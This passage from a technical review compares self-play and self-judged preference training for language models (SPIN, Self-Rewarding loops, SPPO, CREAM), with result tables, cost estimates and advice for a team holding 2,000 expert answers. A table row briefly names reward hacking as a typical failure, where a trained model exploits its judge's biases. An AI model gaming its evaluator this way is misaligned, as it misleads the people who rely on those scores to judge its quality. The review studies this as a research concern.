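| Mistral-7B, outside judge | as above | 8B reward model | 3 | 10.2 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
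| Llama-3, own judge | 3,400 answers | none | 2 | 80.2 | 77.6 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3, outside judge | 3,400 answers | reward model, answer keys | 2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 82.1 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the self-judged loop finished 11 points ahead of SPIN, even though only SPIN received new reference answers. SPIN scored below the starting model for three rounds. Using the judge to pick the rejected answer added only about a point, so most of the difference probably comes from the chosen answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that the model can improve less under SPIN because the chosen answers are fixed, whereas in Self-Rewarding they improve along with the model.

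SPIN fell below its starting score, which a ceiling alone would explain only if the reference answers were poor by this measure. SPIN may also have overshot, as expected from its exact update when $\beta$ is small. Its average answer length went from 1,712 characters to 1,150, then 1,705 and 1,404, and SPIN-Fair's followed the same zigzag. Better tuning might have avoided this, and Wang, Wang and colleagues were running SPIN as a baseline for their own method.

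SPIN did better on other measures. In the same experiment, its MT-Bench score rose from 4.81 to 5.11, although the self-judged loop reached 5.66. *IRIS* (2026) reports that every self-play method it tested, including SPIN, beat supervised training on benchmarks that included mathematics and instruction following. The Llama-3.1 result is therefore evidence that SPIN is a poor way to win chat comparisons, but not that it is ineffective in general. Most of the reference answers came from UltraFeedback, where other language models wrote them, so it is unclear how well SPIN would have done with expert answers.

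A judge was not enough by itself either. When Wang, Wang and colleagues trained the same model to imitate its own top-rated answers, without using any rejected ones, the win rate peaked at 9.6 per cent in the second round and had fallen to 6.6 per cent by the last.

The outside judges did better than the models' own judges on both Mistral-7B and Llama-3, although the one for Llama-3 also had the answer keys. On Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the model's own judge with the 6-billion-parameter version of the outside judge AutoJ made little difference, but the 13-billion-parameter version gave a clear improvement. On Mistral-7B, however, SCIR used only the model's own scores and finished 9 points ahead of the outside reward model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on other models' answers put the reward model at a disadvantage.

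### Needs, ceilings, failures and costs

The table compares the three approaches. The last row is based on the original set-ups, in which SPIN generates one answer per prompt, Self-Rewarding generates four and rates each three times, and SPPO generates five and compares them with one another.

| | SPIN | Own judge | SPPO with an outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human input | An answer to every training prompt | Prompts, plus seed answers and ratings | Prompts, plus the comparisons behind the judge |
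| Ceiling | The reference answers | Differences the model can recognise | The judge's preferences |
| Typical failure | Overfitting or drift away from the references | The model learns its own biases | The model exploits the judge's biases |
| Work per prompt | 1 answer | 4 answers, 12 ratings | 5 answers, up to 25 comparisons |

SPIN may not even approach its ceiling, the distribution of reference answers. *IRIS* tracked the implicit rewards during SPIN's first round. The margin between reference and generated answers grew, but the rewards of both fell, which means the model became less likely to write the reference answers. *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (2025) found that the similarity in meaning between a Zephyr model's answers and the references fell from 0.788 before SPIN training to 0.736 after the fourth round. A model could match the distribution of reference answers without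 matching each one, but a loop that was approaching that distribution would probably not make the answers less similar.

The clearest difference between a self-judged loop and SPPO is that a self-judging model's errors change every round, while those of SPPO's judge, PairRM, stay the same. Researchers can therefore measure PairRM's errors once, although the model's answers may later drift into areas where PairRM is less accurate. SPPO's results also show that a judge can be useful without being larger than the model it trains.

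SPIN needs the least computing but the most human work. In a self-judged loop, generating the ratings can take more computing than generating the answers. For example, four answers of 1,500 characters come to about 1,000 words, while twelve ratings with justifications of up to 100 words come to as many as 1,200. Meta-Rewarding uses eleven ratings for each of seven answers, or 77 per prompt. SPPO's comparisons take much less computing because PairRM is small and writes no text. Wu and colleagues found that estimating each win rate from two answers gave a final score of 28.3 per cent, almost the same as with five.

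None of these methods can save much by skipping the generation step. In both *IRIS* and *SPACE*, training for longer on the first round's answers produced smaller gains than generating new ones.

### A team with 2,000 expert answers

Suppose a team wants to improve a model of about 8 billion parameters and has 2,000 prompts with expert answers, 20,000 prompts without answers, and no automatic checker. It should first set aside perhaps 300 of the expert-answered prompts for testing and give the model ordinary supervised training on the other 1,700. The resulting model is the baseline that every method below has to improve on.

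SPIN can use only the 1,700 prompts with answers, so the other 20,000 would be unused. The evidence for SPIN-type methods comes from much larger sets. When Wang, Sun and colleagues tested T-SPIN with less data, their smallest subset had 14,000 examples, about eight times this team's 1,700. With so few pairs, chance imbalances between human and generated answers would be about five times as large as with SPIN's original 50,000. One cautious round might still help, but no published run shows that it would.

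The CREAM experiments closely match a self-judged loop, since they began with 3,400 human answers and 21,000 prompts. Llama-3 became less accurate in the first round when it rated its own answers. Ranking answers by implicit reward helped Llama-3 slightly in that round but didn't help Llama-2. This reward compared the model before and after supervised training, so it came entirely from the human answers and needed no ratings. With CREAM's softened labels, Llama-3 gained 3.4 points over three rounds. A 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 rose from 55.4 to 57.5 per cent over two rounds with CREAM and fell to 49.3 per cent without it.

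The softened labels therefore seem worth using if the team wants to rank answers by implicit reward. But the CREAM experiments tested short answers to questions much like the training prompts, and expert work often requires long answers. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) also trains from demonstrations alone, using reinforcement learning. In one experiment it raised Mistral-7B's average benchmark score from 26.4 to 28.3, but that run used more than 40,000 demonstrations.

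The best support for using the 20,000 prompts is SPPO's first round, which used about that many and raised win rates by 7.7 points on Mistral and 8.8 on Llama-3. But SPPO's prompts were general chat requests, and its judge, PairRM, was trained on general human preferences, so the results do not show whether such a judge could rank two opinions on cross-border tax.

Before training, the team can have experts compare 200 pairs of the model's own answers, without seeing the judges' choices, and then check how often each candidate judge agrees with them. The candidates would include the model's own ratings, its implicit reward and one or two outside models. Pairing expert answers with the model's answers would make the test easier, because a judge could pass by recognising the experts' style. With 200 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 65 per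 cent accuracy from guessing.

Label accuracy matters a great deal. If the errors are random, 20,000 pairs labelled at 65 per cent accuracy carry about as much information as 1,800 perfectly labelled pairs, and at 75 per cent accuracy they carry about as much as 5,000. If the errors favour long answers, the team would also need to control for length.

If a judge passes, the team could run one round on half the prompts and keep the rest for a second. Experts would then compare the new model's answers with the supervised model's on the 300 test prompts, again without knowing which model wrote which. A test of this size would clearly detect a 60–40 preference but not a 53–47 one, so the team could easily miss the small gains typical of later rounds. A second round makes sense only if the first produced a clear improvement. If no judge is much more accurate than chance, preference training on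 the 20,000 prompts has little chance of helping, and the team would do better to pay for more expert answers or comparisons.
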